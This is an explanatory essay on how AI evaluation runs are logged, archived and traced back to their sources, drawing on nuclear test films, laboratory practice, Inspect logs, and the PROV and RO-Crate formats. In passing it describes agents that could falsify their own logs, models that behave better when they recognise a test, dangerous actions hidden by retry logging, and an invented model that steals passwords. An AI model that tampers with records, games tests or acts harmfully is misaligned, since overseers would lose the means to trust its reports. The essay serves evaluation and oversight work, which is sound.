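### Films of nuclear tests

Between 1945 and 1962, the United States conducted 210 atmospheric nuclear tests. Fifty or more cameras recorded each one, some at around 2,400 frames per second. Physicists used the films to measure each test's *yield*, the energy it released. A 1963 treaty ended such tests, and about 10,000 films sat in high-security vaults across the country, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Weapon Physicist Declassifies Rescued Nuclear Test Films*.

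Greg Spriggs, a weapons physicist at Livermore, returned to the films of nuclear tests because his new computer code disagreed with the published measurements. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL releases newly declassified test videos* reports that he traced the disagreement to errors in the old data, which reached 20% to 30% in some cases. Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s had projected each frame onto a grid and judged the size of the fireball by eye before the projector's heat began to melt the film. Spriggs says most of their results were "pretty accurate", so the large corrections are not typical.

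It does not take a large mistake to produce an error of that size. In a well-known approximation by the physicist G. I. Taylor, the energy E of an explosion is proportional to

ρR⁵ / t²

where ρ is the density of the air and R is the radius of the fireball at time t. An analyst who places the edge of the fireball 5% too far out will overestimate the yield by 28%, because 1.05⁵ is 1.28. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that the digital scans show this edge more clearly. Software now measures every frame, and the team also estimates the yield from other effects, such as the timing of the two flashes of light and the rise of the cloud, and checks whether the estimates agree. Murray (2017), in *Summary of the Atmospheric Test Data (Film Scanning and Re-Analysis) Project*, expected the uncertainty in the yields to shrink by up to a factor of ten, though that was a forecast for the project.

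The film lasts at most 100 years. Copying it onto new film saves the picture but changes it in unpredictable ways, so Murray considers such copies scientifically worthless. The Livermore team scans the originals twice, once for the darker shades and once for the lighter ones, and saves each frame separately. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Newly Digitized Nitrate Reels Show Earliest Days of Nuclear Testing* (2024) reports that three of 68 reels on flammable nitrate stock were past saving. They held original footage of early tests, including Trinity, the first nuclear explosion. Staff blew up the three reels at the explosives range.

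The films matter to physicists as well as historians. The United States no longer tests its nuclear weapons and relies on simulations to certify them, and physicists check those simulations against measurements from the old explosions. If a yield measured in 1955 was wrong by 25%, a correct simulation could look faulty today.

### Good Laboratory Practice

JADE's members and the Livermore team rescued records that nobody had prepared for long-term storage. In safety testing of drugs and chemicals, by contrast, regulations set the archiving requirements before a study begins. These rules grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when US inspectors found that some laboratories, notably the contractor Industrial Bio-Test, had reported animal studies that their own records did not support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Good Laboratory Practice regulations in 1978. The Organisation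 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) followed with its Principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997.

The FDA defines raw data as the original records of a study, or exact copies of them, that are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. Besides measurements, the OECD Principles require archives to hold the study plan, calibration records, staff training records, validation documents for computer systems and every earlier version of the laboratory's procedures.

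Management must name one person, usually called the archivist, to be responsible for the archive. The study director, who runs the experiment, must make sure the records go there when the study ends. Only authorised people may enter the archive, and staff must log whatever goes in or out. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, its archive passes to the company that commissioned the study. The JADE collaboration had no such rule when it wound down.

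Retention periods vary widely. The FDA's laboratory rules require laboratories to keep records for the shortest of three periods: two years after the agency approves the product, five years after the company submits the results, or, if it never submits them, two years after the study ends. European Union law requires sponsors and investigators to keep a clinical trial's master file for at least 25 years. A period long enough for inspectors may be much too short for researchers who want to reuse the data. The first new results from the revived JADE data appeared in 1998, twelve years after the detector stopped, and a five-year rule would have let DESY destroy the tapes long before then.

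Inspectors judge the individual entries by five criteria, for which the FDA uses the acronym ALCOA:

- *Attributable*: the record shows who or what made the entry, and when.
- *Legible*: people can read and understand it for as long as the archive must keep it.
- *Contemporaneous*: someone made the entry at the time of the observation, and did not reconstruct it later.
- *Original*: it is the first recording or a verified true copy.
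- *Accurate*: it is correct, and any correction leaves the old entry visible, with a date, a name and a reason.

An AI evaluation harness could meet most of these criteria by recording each tool call as it happens, with the time and the component that produced it. A summary that the agent writes at the end would be neither contemporaneous nor original, even if it were accurate.

The main benefit of keeping good records is that fewer experiments have to be repeated, which is easy to overlook. Since 1981, OECD countries have agreed to accept one another's safety tests if laboratories follow the organisation's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. Inspectors can examine the archive of an animal study in one country, and the company does not have to repeat the study for another. Good records let an inspector see how the laboratory carried out a study, but they do not make a badly designed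 study valid.

### Rules the three fields share

The examples from all three fields support keeping the rawest record that someone can afford. Livermore went back to the original films, and laboratory inspectors ask for original entries. JADE is a more complicated example, because its members discarded the raw data and still obtained an excellent result. Basaglia and colleagues place JADE at level 4, because its software can still reconstruct events from what remains. But nobody can now apply better methods to the discarded signals, and the 600 gigabytes that were too much to keep in the 1990s would fit on the same cheap memory stick. People deciding what to discard should consider that storage will probably become cheaper and that they will not be able to repeat the experiment.

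Keeping a record also means keeping the software and knowledge needed to read it. *The DPHEP Study Group* (2013) sums up preservation as "not about the data, but about still being able to analyse it". Freezing the old software does not solve this permanently. Basaglia and colleagues report that an analysis of public data from CMS, a detector at CERN near Geneva, stopped working when the data servers tightened their security requirements and the old operating system could not meet them. AI evaluation transcripts are easier to read than JADE's binary files, but a column of scores between 0 and 1 cannot be interpreted if the scoring prompt has been lost.

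The evidence is weaker for the rule that someone other than the experimenter should have custody. Regulated laboratories partly follow it by separating the archivist's job from the study director's, although both may work for the same company. Clinical research goes further. The 2016 revision of ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, states that a trial's sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that investigators report. Los Alamos, by contrast, has custody of the nuclear films and also designs nuclear weapons.

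At DESY, the laboratory's computer centre held the experimenters' tapes and nearly destroyed them because it wanted the space, but the experimenters saved them. Something similar happened with BABAR's data, which other centres had to take over after the host laboratory ended its support in 2021. An independent custodian makes tampering harder, but protects against neglect only if it has a duty to keep the records and money to do so. Former experimenters have a stake in how their work is judged, which makes them less credible custodians, but they are often the only people who care whether the files survive. It would be sensible for both the independent custodian and the experimenters to keep a copy.

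### Where AI evaluation differs

Tonkin and Tourte (2024), in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, find few established practices for preserving AI work. Borrowing from older sciences is a reasonable start, although the comparison does not hold in several respects.

AI evaluators mostly have the advantage of small data. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of a million tokens takes up four megabytes, so JADE's original terabyte would hold 250,000 of them. An evaluator of text-based agents can therefore usually keep every word. Saving the model's internal activity takes far more space. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, saving them all takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for the same transcript. Anyone who has the weights can recompute these numbers almost exactly from the transcript, so it is better to store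 the weights. If the model is closed, only the provider can save the weights or the internal activity.

Transcripts are also less interchangeable than collisions. JADE's physicists drew their conclusions from tens of thousands of similar events, and losing a random tenth of them would have increased the statistical error by only about 5%. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, the finding depends on that one transcript. Keeping only a random sample is therefore a much riskier way to save space in AI evaluation than in physics.

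Secrecy is a harder problem. JADE's members could publish everything without changing how electrons collide, but if an evaluator publishes test tasks, developers may train models on them, and a high score may then reflect memory. The archive may therefore have to stay closed while the test is in use, which is also when outsiders most want to check it. Releasing only part of the record can leave them unable to do so. According to Murray, Livermore's public films are reduced in size and lack timing information, so anyone can watch the explosion, but nobody can check the yield with Taylor's formula, which requires the time t. A redacted transcript can likewise be readable but lack the information needed to check a score.

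The US government owned the bombs, the films and the computer codes, but in an AI evaluation the provider and the evaluator each hold part of what belongs in the archive, and neither has to share its part with the other. Any human participants may also have rights over the record. Tonkin and Tourte point to the right under European law to ask for personal data to be erased. Erasure can remove material from an archive that is supposed to stay unchanged.

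The greatest difference is that an AI agent with access to the disk that holds its log might alter or invent entries, whereas a fireball could not change the film that recorded it. Good Laboratory Practice is the closest precedent, because it was designed on the assumption that the people who write the records may have reasons to falsify them. Yet its signatures work partly because a person who signs a false entry can lose a career or go to prison. Those penalties do not apply to an agent, so evaluators have to rely on technical separation and keep the log where the agent cannot write to it.

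Separation does not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, because even a perfect transcript will then record unrepresentative behaviour. Clinical researchers have a related problem with patients who know which treatment they are getting, and they deal with it by hiding that information, which is called *blinding*. They build blinding into the design of the trial because an archivist cannot add it later. Published transcripts can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test more easily.

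## What the record of a run has to contain

Most people see an evaluation result only as a row on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. In this invented example, a model called K-2 has worked through 40 tasks about faults in computer systems:

| Model | Test | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| K-2 | Fault-finding, 40 tasks | 75.0% |

In one of the 40 tasks, the agent had to search the log files of a London shop and report when a payment first failed. A full record of that task might look like this:

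| Layer | Entry for this task | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and prompt | "Find the first failed payment on 3 July and give its local time." Expected answer: 15:05. Also the full system prompt and tool descriptions | Did the instructions ask for local time? |
| Model and settings | Evaluator requested K-2; provider reported K-2, version of 12 June. Reasoning effort unset, so the provider's default applied. Limit of 4,000 tokens per reply | Did a rival score higher because its default effort is higher? |
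| Harness and scorer versions | Harness 2.3 at a named commit, without local changes. Scorer 1.4 | Did last month's rise in scores come from a new scorer? |
| Environment | Hashes of the container image and of each log file. System clock in UTC | Did the log files really contain the expected answer? |
| Events with times | 10:02:11, model searches for "failed". 10:02:12, tool returns a line stamped 14:05 UTC. 10:02:19, model answers | Did the agent find the time or guess it? |
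| Raw output | "The payment failed at 14:05 UTC, which is 15:05 in London." | Did the scorer read the answer correctly? |
| Score for the item | Extracted answer 14:05, so a fail | Which tasks did the model fail? |
| Errors and aborted runs | First attempt stopped at 09:58 when the container ran out of memory. Partial transcript attached | Did the evaluator discard attempts that were going badly? |
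| Human interventions | 11:30, a reviewer changed the mark to a pass, because the scorer had taken the first time in the answer | Who changed the mark, and why? |

The reviewer's correction raised the result from 29 passes (72.5%) to 30 (75%). Someone who sees only the leaderboard row can't know about the correction or check it.

### What missing layers hide

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) checked published records from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford University, by rerunning fourteen tests on three models. On one test, which involves matching product listings, the published run and the new run had no items in common. Both had used the same recipe, but the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order and so selected different examples. The mismatch was visible in the stored text of the items, and would have been missed if the records had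 given just the dataset's name.

On another test, HELM's records for Pythia, a family of open models, contained empty answers, which had scored zero. The local copies produced real answers, which scored low but above zero. An investigator who had only the scores would have taken the zeros for wrong answers.

On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores agreed, which Batzner and colleagues consider consistent with random sampling. Two runs with the same average can disagree much more than that. If each passes 70 of 100 tasks, they may disagree on anywhere from none to 60 of them.

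The version of the scorer matters even when the score comes from a simple formula. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Here L is the model's total prediction error over the text, and N is the text's length. One common script measures length in tokens, and another program uses words. For Llama-2-7B, with the same text and the same L, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 from the first and 8.79 from the second. The gap corresponds to about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who found the two figures in different papers that didn't name the scorer might conclude that one team had a much better model.

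The record has to include aborted attempts because the pass rate depends on how they are counted. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts crash and the model passes 48 of the other 80. The pass rate is 60% if the crashes are excluded and 48% if they count as failures. Which is fair depends on why the attempts crashed. A full disk on the evaluator's server is not the model's fault, but a model that deletes its own working files has failed the task. If the evaluator kept only the finished attempts, nobody can tell why the others crashed.

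### The Inspect log

A harness can capture most of these layers automatically. Inspect, the open-source harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does much of this by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every test run, even if an error stops the run.

Inspect's default file format, .eval, is a compressed archive. Its header holds the settings and overall scores, and each test item, which Inspect calls a *sample*, has its own entry. Software can read the header or a single sample without loading the rest, which helps because some logs run to several gigabytes. Inspect saves images and other large blocks of repeated content only once, as attachments, and refers to them wherever they recur. It can also write plain JSON, which has the same content but typically takes eight times as much space.

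UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* list the fields one by one. Grouped by layer, they are as follows:

| Layer | What Inspect records by default | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task and prompt | Name, version and arguments of the test; location of the dataset; input and expected answer of each sample | Dataset items outside the run |
| Model and settings | Model name and address; generation settings; tokens used; any switch to a fallback model | Most raw requests and replies |
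| Harness and scorer | Code commit; a flag for uncommitted changes; package versions; scorer names and settings | The uncommitted changes themselves |
| Environment | Type of sandbox; optional configuration file; setup script; list of files copied in | A hash of the container image; a copy of the files after the run |
| Events | Every model call, tool call and sandbox command, with start and end times | Sandbox input and output beyond 100 lines |
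| Scores | Value, extracted answer and explanation for each sample; all earlier values | The scorer's code, which only the commit or package version identifies |
| Errors | Error messages; the limit that stopped a sample; numbers of planned and completed samples | Most of the transcript of a retried attempt |
| Human interventions | Approvals and refusals of tool calls; typed input; changes to settings during the run, with author and time | Anything people do outside the harness, such as restarting a server |

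Evaluators can close some of these gaps easily, for example by committing any changes to the test's code before starting a run. Otherwise, the log shows that the code had uncommitted changes but not what they were.

Recording the environment takes more work. A *sandbox* is the isolated system in which the agent's commands run, and it often starts from a container image, a packaged set of files and programs. The configuration file may refer to the image by a name that can later point to a different image. An investigator who has only that name cannot tell whether the agent overlooked a program or the sandbox did not contain it. Inspect logs every change to its own store of variables, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes a function that rebuilds the store by replaying those changes, but the store is separate from the files in the sandbox. Evaluators can add the image's hash to the log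 as extra metadata, and they should also archive the image.

For safety evaluations, the most serious gap may be how retries are logged. When Inspect retries a sample after an error, the log keeps the error message and only the events that followed the last model call before the error. If the agent did something dangerous twenty steps before the crash and behaved well on the second attempt, the log will show only the good behaviour.

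Resuming an interrupted evaluation is safer because Inspect writes a new file and keeps the old one. But the new file reuses finished samples from the old one, so it may combine answers from different days. Each sample's start time shows whether this happened.

Inspect always saves its own version of the messages, but it saves the exact request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless complete logging is turned on. The exact requests are useful because the settings in the log can differ from those the provider received. UK AISI's *Reasoning* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later models reject a temperature setting when they reason at their default effort, so Inspect drops the setting with a warning. An evaluator may then report a temperature of zero that OpenAI never received.

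Even the raw request does not always show which model ran or at what reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro currently handles requests for low effort at high effort, and DeepSeek has indicated that this will change, so identical requests may soon be handled differently. Mistral redirects requests for its retired Magistral models to newer ones. Two models can also run at different effort levels when the setting is left blank, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium.

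A good record holds the setting the evaluator chose, the setting the harness sent, and whatever the provider reported back. Inspect also saves the IDs that providers attach to their replies, so an evaluator can ask a provider about a particular call for as long as the provider keeps its logs.

### Formats for sharing results

Other harnesses write different logs, and many published scores come without any log. *Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for results with or without logs. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

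Each record covers the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. An optional second file holds the prompts, outputs and scores of individual items, including an agent's tool calls. The format also has fields for facts the evaluator may take for granted, such as whether they work for the model's developer and whether a higher score is better.

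Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. If a source does not give the temperature, the record lists it as unknown instead of giving a default value. If two sources report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both. Nobody can alter a record after the maintainers accept it, and corrections go through a separate procedure.

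This makes the database broad, but many of its records contain little beyond a score. Averaged over the 31 formats, 23% of records give the temperature, 23% the maximum length of a reply, and 27% the service that ran the model. Across all records, under 2% name the service, because the largest sources rarely do. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so the database mostly reflects what researchers report in their papers.

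OpenEval is a public collection of more than 8 million responses to 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks. Each entry contains the text of one test item and the responses of all the models tested on it. Every response has an identifier that begins with the item's identifier, which links the two. The entry also includes the exact input, the settings, the available tools, the raw output and the scores.

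When a model did the scoring, OpenEval includes that model's name and instructions. In the published example, GPT-4o gave a response from Gemini 3 Pro Preview a score of 0.78. The entry contains the checklist GPT-4o used but omits which dated version of GPT-4o it was. The only timestamp in the example is for when a contributor added the item, so a reader cannot tell when Gemini answered.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the paper behind OpenEval, argues that researchers should release item-level results as a standard part of publication. OpenEval's layout is well suited to finding badly worded questions by comparing many models' answers to each one. It is less suitable for long agent runs because the documented fields include no timed sequence of events.

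Neither format can replace a log that the harness writes during the run. Batzner and colleagues provide a converter for Inspect logs, but it cannot add information that is missing from those logs.

### What published results omit

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much information accompanies published results. They combined data from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of the benchmarks to get 101,843 results (101,955 by the count in their main text) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They then checked these results for the minimum information needed for a re-run. Every test needed the temperature and the maximum reply length, and agent tests also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

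Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results gave the plan or the limits. The test was lenient, because Reuel and colleagues did not require random seeds or hardware. On a fuller list of 28 fields, which also covers a benchmark's purpose and known limitations, the median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three fields.

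For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had published results. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the independent reports contained 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs.

Reuel and colleagues compared scores in 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. They did not allow for random variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Without the settings for each run, readers cannot tell which differences are due to chance and which are due to procedure.

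These figures describe public reports, and the evaluators may keep much better records privately. The collection may also have missed settings that a developer gave elsewhere, such as in an appendix. A temperature may be missing because some newer models do not accept one. The missing limits on agents are harder to excuse, because an agent allowed 500 steps may pass tasks that it could not finish in 50.

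### Reasoning that providers hide

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In a safety evaluation, this reasoning may be the most informative part of the transcript, because it can show whether the agent suspected it was being tested or knew it was breaking a rule. But UK AISI notes that full or summarised reasoning is available only "in some cases".

The model's reasoning can reach the evaluator as plain text, a summary or encrypted data. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, distinguishes these forms in its documentation page *ReasoningDetailUnion*. AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock* describes a field in Amazon's cloud service for reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted "for trust and safety reasons". Providers may also want to prevent competitors from training models on the text.

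A summary of the model's reasoning is useful for following what the agent did, but it is weak evidence that something did not happen. If ten pages of reasoning contain one sentence about being tested, the summary may omit it, and outsiders have no original to check. A provider may also change how it produces summaries, so a difference between two archived runs may come from the summariser.

Encrypted reasoning is worth storing even though evaluators cannot read it, because the provider might agree to decrypt it for an investigation, though it may no longer have the key by then. When a provider returns no reasoning, the number of reasoning tokens still shows how much there was. That number can be zero, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they treat as easy, even at a high effort setting.

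The record should state whether the saved reasoning text is complete or a summary. OpenEval's example entry has a field for the model's "thinking" but doesn't show which kind of text it holds, so a later reader could easily mistake one for the other. The record should also include the full input to every model call. Inspect has a setting for how much earlier reasoning it sends back to the model, so the input to an agent's tenth step may not include its reasoning from the first.

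A claim that a model showed no sign of recognising the test is much weaker if the evaluator read only summaries of its reasoning. Even the complete reasoning text may leave out things that influenced the model's answers.

### What full logging costs

Some evaluators object that keeping everything is too expensive. This can be true if the software stores the data carelessly. A language model needs the whole conversation again at every step, so a simple log of all requests contains the first message once for every call. If each of N steps adds s tokens, the log grows to

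s × N(N + 1) / 2

tokens. For 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at four bytes per token. The conversation itself has only 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 megabytes. Inspect now stores each repeated message once and compresses the result more tightly. UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent tests shrank by a factor of about ten, and logs of longer tasks by much more.

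Rerunning the tests would cost far more than storing the text. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That figure excludes agent tests, repeated runs and human labelling, which would raise it considerably.

Storage size is a stronger objection to keeping video, screenshots and copies of the sandbox, which can take up gigabytes per run, but evaluators can avoid storing much of this data. A thousand runs that start from the same container image need only one stored copy, and each record can refer to it by its hash. After a run, saving only the files that changed is often enough.

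Staff time may cost more than storage. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. This is a good reason to have the harness write the record and to ask people only for what software cannot capture, such as why a reviewer changed a mark.

Full logs can contain passwords, personal data or dangerous instructions. UK AISI keeps the addresses for Inspect's notifications out of its logs to avoid exposing secrets. Evaluators should remove live passwords, but for other sensitive content it is better to restrict access to the log than to record less.

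How much to log can reasonably depend on the run's purpose. Inspect's default logging is enough for a quick test during development. The evaluator should turn on complete logging before the run starts if a developer or a government may later use the result to decide whether a model is safe to release.

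## Provenance: tracing a score back to what produced it

A complete log records what happened in one run, but a published score usually depends on more than the run. Someone may have scored the transcripts weeks later, corrected the scores after a complaint, and copied the result into two reports. If an error then turns up, readers can find out which numbers it affects if the evaluator has recorded each number's *provenance*, meaning the chain of inputs, processes and responsible parties behind it.

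### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for such records called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out its data model, which suits any subject and has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. The transcripts, the scorer's code and the score are all entities.
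- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The run is one activity, and scoring its transcripts is another.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

"Agent" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere in AI evaluation, because it covers the person who starts the run as well as the AI system under test.

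Four relations do most of the work:

| Relation | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity | The scoring used the transcripts |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to an activity | The scoring generated the score |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier entity | The score came from the transcripts |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to an agent | The laboratory was responsible for the run |

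The names are in the past tense because they describe what happened. PROV represents the intended steps separately, in an entity called a *plan*. If the evaluator records the test protocol as the plan, a reader can compare it with what happened.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use. In an example from Moreau and Missier, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. An AI agent may likewise open ten files and base its answer on one. The log shows that it opened all ten, but someone has to judge which one the answer came from, and PROV has no rule for deciding.

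### Two scores from the same transcripts

In this invented example, a laboratory gives 100 tasks to a model called K-3, and version 1 of its scorer passes 62 of them. A reviewer notices that the scorer accepts any reply containing the right answer, even one that lists several answers without choosing between them. Seven replies passed this way. Version 2 requires a single answer and passes 55 of the same transcripts.

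The graph below follows the order of events. (PROV's own relations point the other way, from each result back to its origin.)

```
tasks, K-3 --> run --> transcripts --+--> scoring 1 --> 62% --> first report
                                     |        ^
                                     |    scorer v1
                                     |        |  revision
                                     |        v
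                                     |    scorer v2
                                     |        |
                                     |        v
                                     +--> scoring 2 --> 55% --> second report
                                     |
                                     +--> search for password theft --> 3 cases
```

In PROV's notation, the second scoring takes six lines:

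```
used(scoring2, transcripts)
used(scoring2, scorer_v2)
wasGeneratedBy(score_55, scoring2)
wasDerivedFrom(score_55, transcripts)
wasDerivedFrom(scorer_v2, scorer_v1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(scoring2, laboratory)
```

The laboratory adds these lines and deletes nothing, so the graph contains both scores. To find out what the bug affects, a reader starts at scorer version 1 and follows the arrows to every result that depended on it:

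| Claim | What it rests on | Status after the bug |
|---|---|---|
| K-3 passed 62 tasks | The transcripts and scorer v1 | True of what v1 reported, but too high as a count of correct answers |
| K-3 passed 55 tasks | The transcripts and scorer v2 | Stands, unless v2 has a bug too |
| K-3 beat a rival that scored 58% | Both models' transcripts and scorer v1 | Open until someone scores the rival's transcripts with v2 |
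| K-3 stole passwords in three tasks | The transcripts and a separate search | Unaffected |

People are most likely to overlook the comparison with the rival. Someone who corrects only K-3's score would conclude that the rival is better, although the rival's 58% may contain the same error.

In PROV, scorer version 2 is a *revision* of version 1, which implies that it keeps much of the original's content. The 55% is not a revision of the 62%, because the second scoring started from the transcripts and did not use the first result. The laboratory should leave the 62% in place and attach a note that explains the error. It should not use PROV's *invalidation* relation to mark the score as wrong, because that relation means that an entity has been destroyed or has expired and is no longer available.

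Whoever wrote version 1 may not agree that it had a bug. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for working with the model, two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid PROV. Each can put their statements into a *bundle*, a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity. A bundle therefore has its own author and date, so readers deciding whether the scorer was faulty can see whether the laboratory or an outsider made that claim.

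An evaluator could write most of this in a plain text file, which may be enough for a single run with one scorer. Inspect's logs already keep earlier values when a score changes, but they don't cover the reports and comparisons that people later built on those values. A graph is more useful for tracing those, though a person or program has to keep adding to it, and a search will miss any claim that nobody linked to the graph.

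### Packaging the graph with its files

A graph is of little use if separated from the files it describes, and the RO-Crate format keeps them together. Any folder becomes a crate when someone adds a file called `ro-crate-metadata.json`, which describes the contents and the people, organisations, software and equipment behind them. The file is written in JSON-LD, a text format whose entries can refer to one another. The current version of RO-Crate came out in June 2026. Chadwick (2026), in *Announcing RO-Crate 1.3*, describes it as extremely similar to the previous one, with changes mainly for people who describe computational workflows.

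An extension called Workflow Run RO-Crate covers the execution of software. Its developers explain in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) that there were already several ways to record provenance, but that the programs that manage scientific workflows had not adopted them in a way that let them exchange records. The extension has three sets of rules, or profiles, which differ in detail:

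- Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Process Run Crate* is for tools that someone ran by hand or from a script. It is enough for a separate scoring step.
- Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Workflow Run Crate* is for a program that drives other tools, as a harness does.
- Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Provenance Run Crate* also describes the individual steps and the files that pass between them.

The second scoring of K-3 could look like this in the metadata file:

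```
{
  "@id": "#scoring-2",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "agent": {"@id": "#laboratory"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "scorer-v2.py"},
  "object": {"@id": "transcripts/"},
  "result": {"@id": "scores-v2.csv"},
  "endTime": "2026-09-14T16:20:00Z"
}
```

The entry corresponds closely to PROV. The action is the activity, "object" and "instrument" are the entities it used, "result" is the entity it generated, and "agent" is the responsible party. The entry for the first scoring has the same "object" but a different "instrument" and "result", so both scores stay in the crate with the transcripts they share.

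The most detailed profile is worth the effort when intermediate results matter. Its documentation gives the example of a small workflow that reverses every line of a text file and then sorts the lines. The reversed text is recorded as the output of the first step and the input to the second, so a reader can check each step separately. A scorer that extracts answers, marks them and computes a percentage has the same structure. If the extracted answers are in the crate, a reader can tell whether a wrong mark came from the extraction or the marking.

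Workflow Run RO-Crate lets the evaluator label a step as failed. If the workflow skipped a step because a condition wasn't met, the crate should contain no action for it. Someone who finds no action for a task can't immediately tell whether the harness skipped it deliberately or a record is missing. The crate should therefore also list the tasks the evaluator planned to run. A smaller inconvenience is that the profile still uses the vocabulary of RO-Crate 1.1, two versions behind the current one.

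### Recording what an AI agent did

The two more detailed profiles assume that someone wrote down the workflow's steps in advance. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the plan may be only the task and a list of tools, and nearly all the useful provenance describes what happened during the run.

PROV can express the basic sequence of model and tool calls. A model call uses a prompt and generates a reply. A tool call uses the reply and generates a result, which the next model call uses. If one AI agent sends a message to another, the relation *wasInformedBy* can link their activities even if nobody saved the message.

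PROV has no specific types for prompts, model calls or tool calls, because it dates from 2013 and is meant to suit every field, but each field can add its own. The main benefit of an extension for AI agents is a shared vocabulary, which lets software find every model call in records from different harnesses. The extension also needs standard attributes for details that PROV does not define, such as the model name a service reported or the number of tokens it used.

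Responsibility is harder to record. When an AI agent starts a second one to do part of its task, PROV can state that the second *acted on behalf of* the first, and the first on behalf of the evaluator. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of department, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV does not specify to what degree, so an investigator can use the graph to find out who delegated what to whom but not to settle how much blame each party deserves.

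Influence inside a long conversation is also difficult to trace. The model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, so its fiftieth call uses the results of all 49 earlier tool calls. Over the whole run, that makes 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 1,225 "used" links from model calls to earlier results. These links are all correct, but they show only which results were in the model's context when it acted. Finding out which one led the agent to delete a file, for example, requires an experiment, such as removing one result and sampling the model's next step again.

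### Which model was it?

The evaluator can save almost everything in the K-3 graph as a file, except K-3 itself if it runs behind a provider's endpoint. This makes the model's identity the least certain part of the provenance record. The evaluator can record which model they requested and which model the service reported in its reply, but neither establishes which weights produced the reply.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges. For three judges, they had only an identifier from a service, and they warn in their table of judges that this is the service's own declaration and not a verified hash of the weights. For two others, they hashed the model files installed on their own machines. They define a judge by its weights, prompt template, marking instructions, decoding settings, verdict-reading program and serving software, and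 count a change to any of these as a new judge. By that standard, a record that says only "scorer version 2" is not enough for a language-model scorer, because each of the six components needs its own version number.

The model name in each reply is still worth saving, because it can differ from the name in the request. When Zhu and Zhang asked for GPT-4.1, every reply named the version of 14 April 2025. Providers can also redirect an undated name or, as one did in mid-2026, withdraw it. Comparing the saved names will show whether the reported version changed during an evaluation, but not whether the provider made a change it didn't report.

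Documentation is not a reliable guide to how a provider's service behaves. Before comparing providers, Zhu and Zhang made 270 test calls to check whether the settings they needed worked as described, and in four cases they did not. Some services rejected settings that they were supposed to ignore, and one reply was 39 times the documented length limit.

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report how firmly it identifies its model, on a scale of three levels. The last column applies their scale to the invented example:

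| Level | How the evaluator identifies the model | What the evaluator may claim | How to word K-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | By name only | How the service visibly behaved during the period of observation | "The service called K-3 passed 55 of 100 tasks on 3 May" |
| L1 | By an identifier that the provider ties to one snapshot or deployment | The weights were fixed, but identical requests may still get different replies | "The weights that the provider identifies as K-3 of 12 April passed 55 of 100 tasks" |
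| L2 | By a hash of weights that the evaluator hosts, with batch-invariant kernels, a fixed type of hardware and a fixed software version | Replies repeat far more reliably than on a shared endpoint while the server is quiet, but exact repetition needs testing | "The weights with this hash passed 55 of 100 tasks on this server" |

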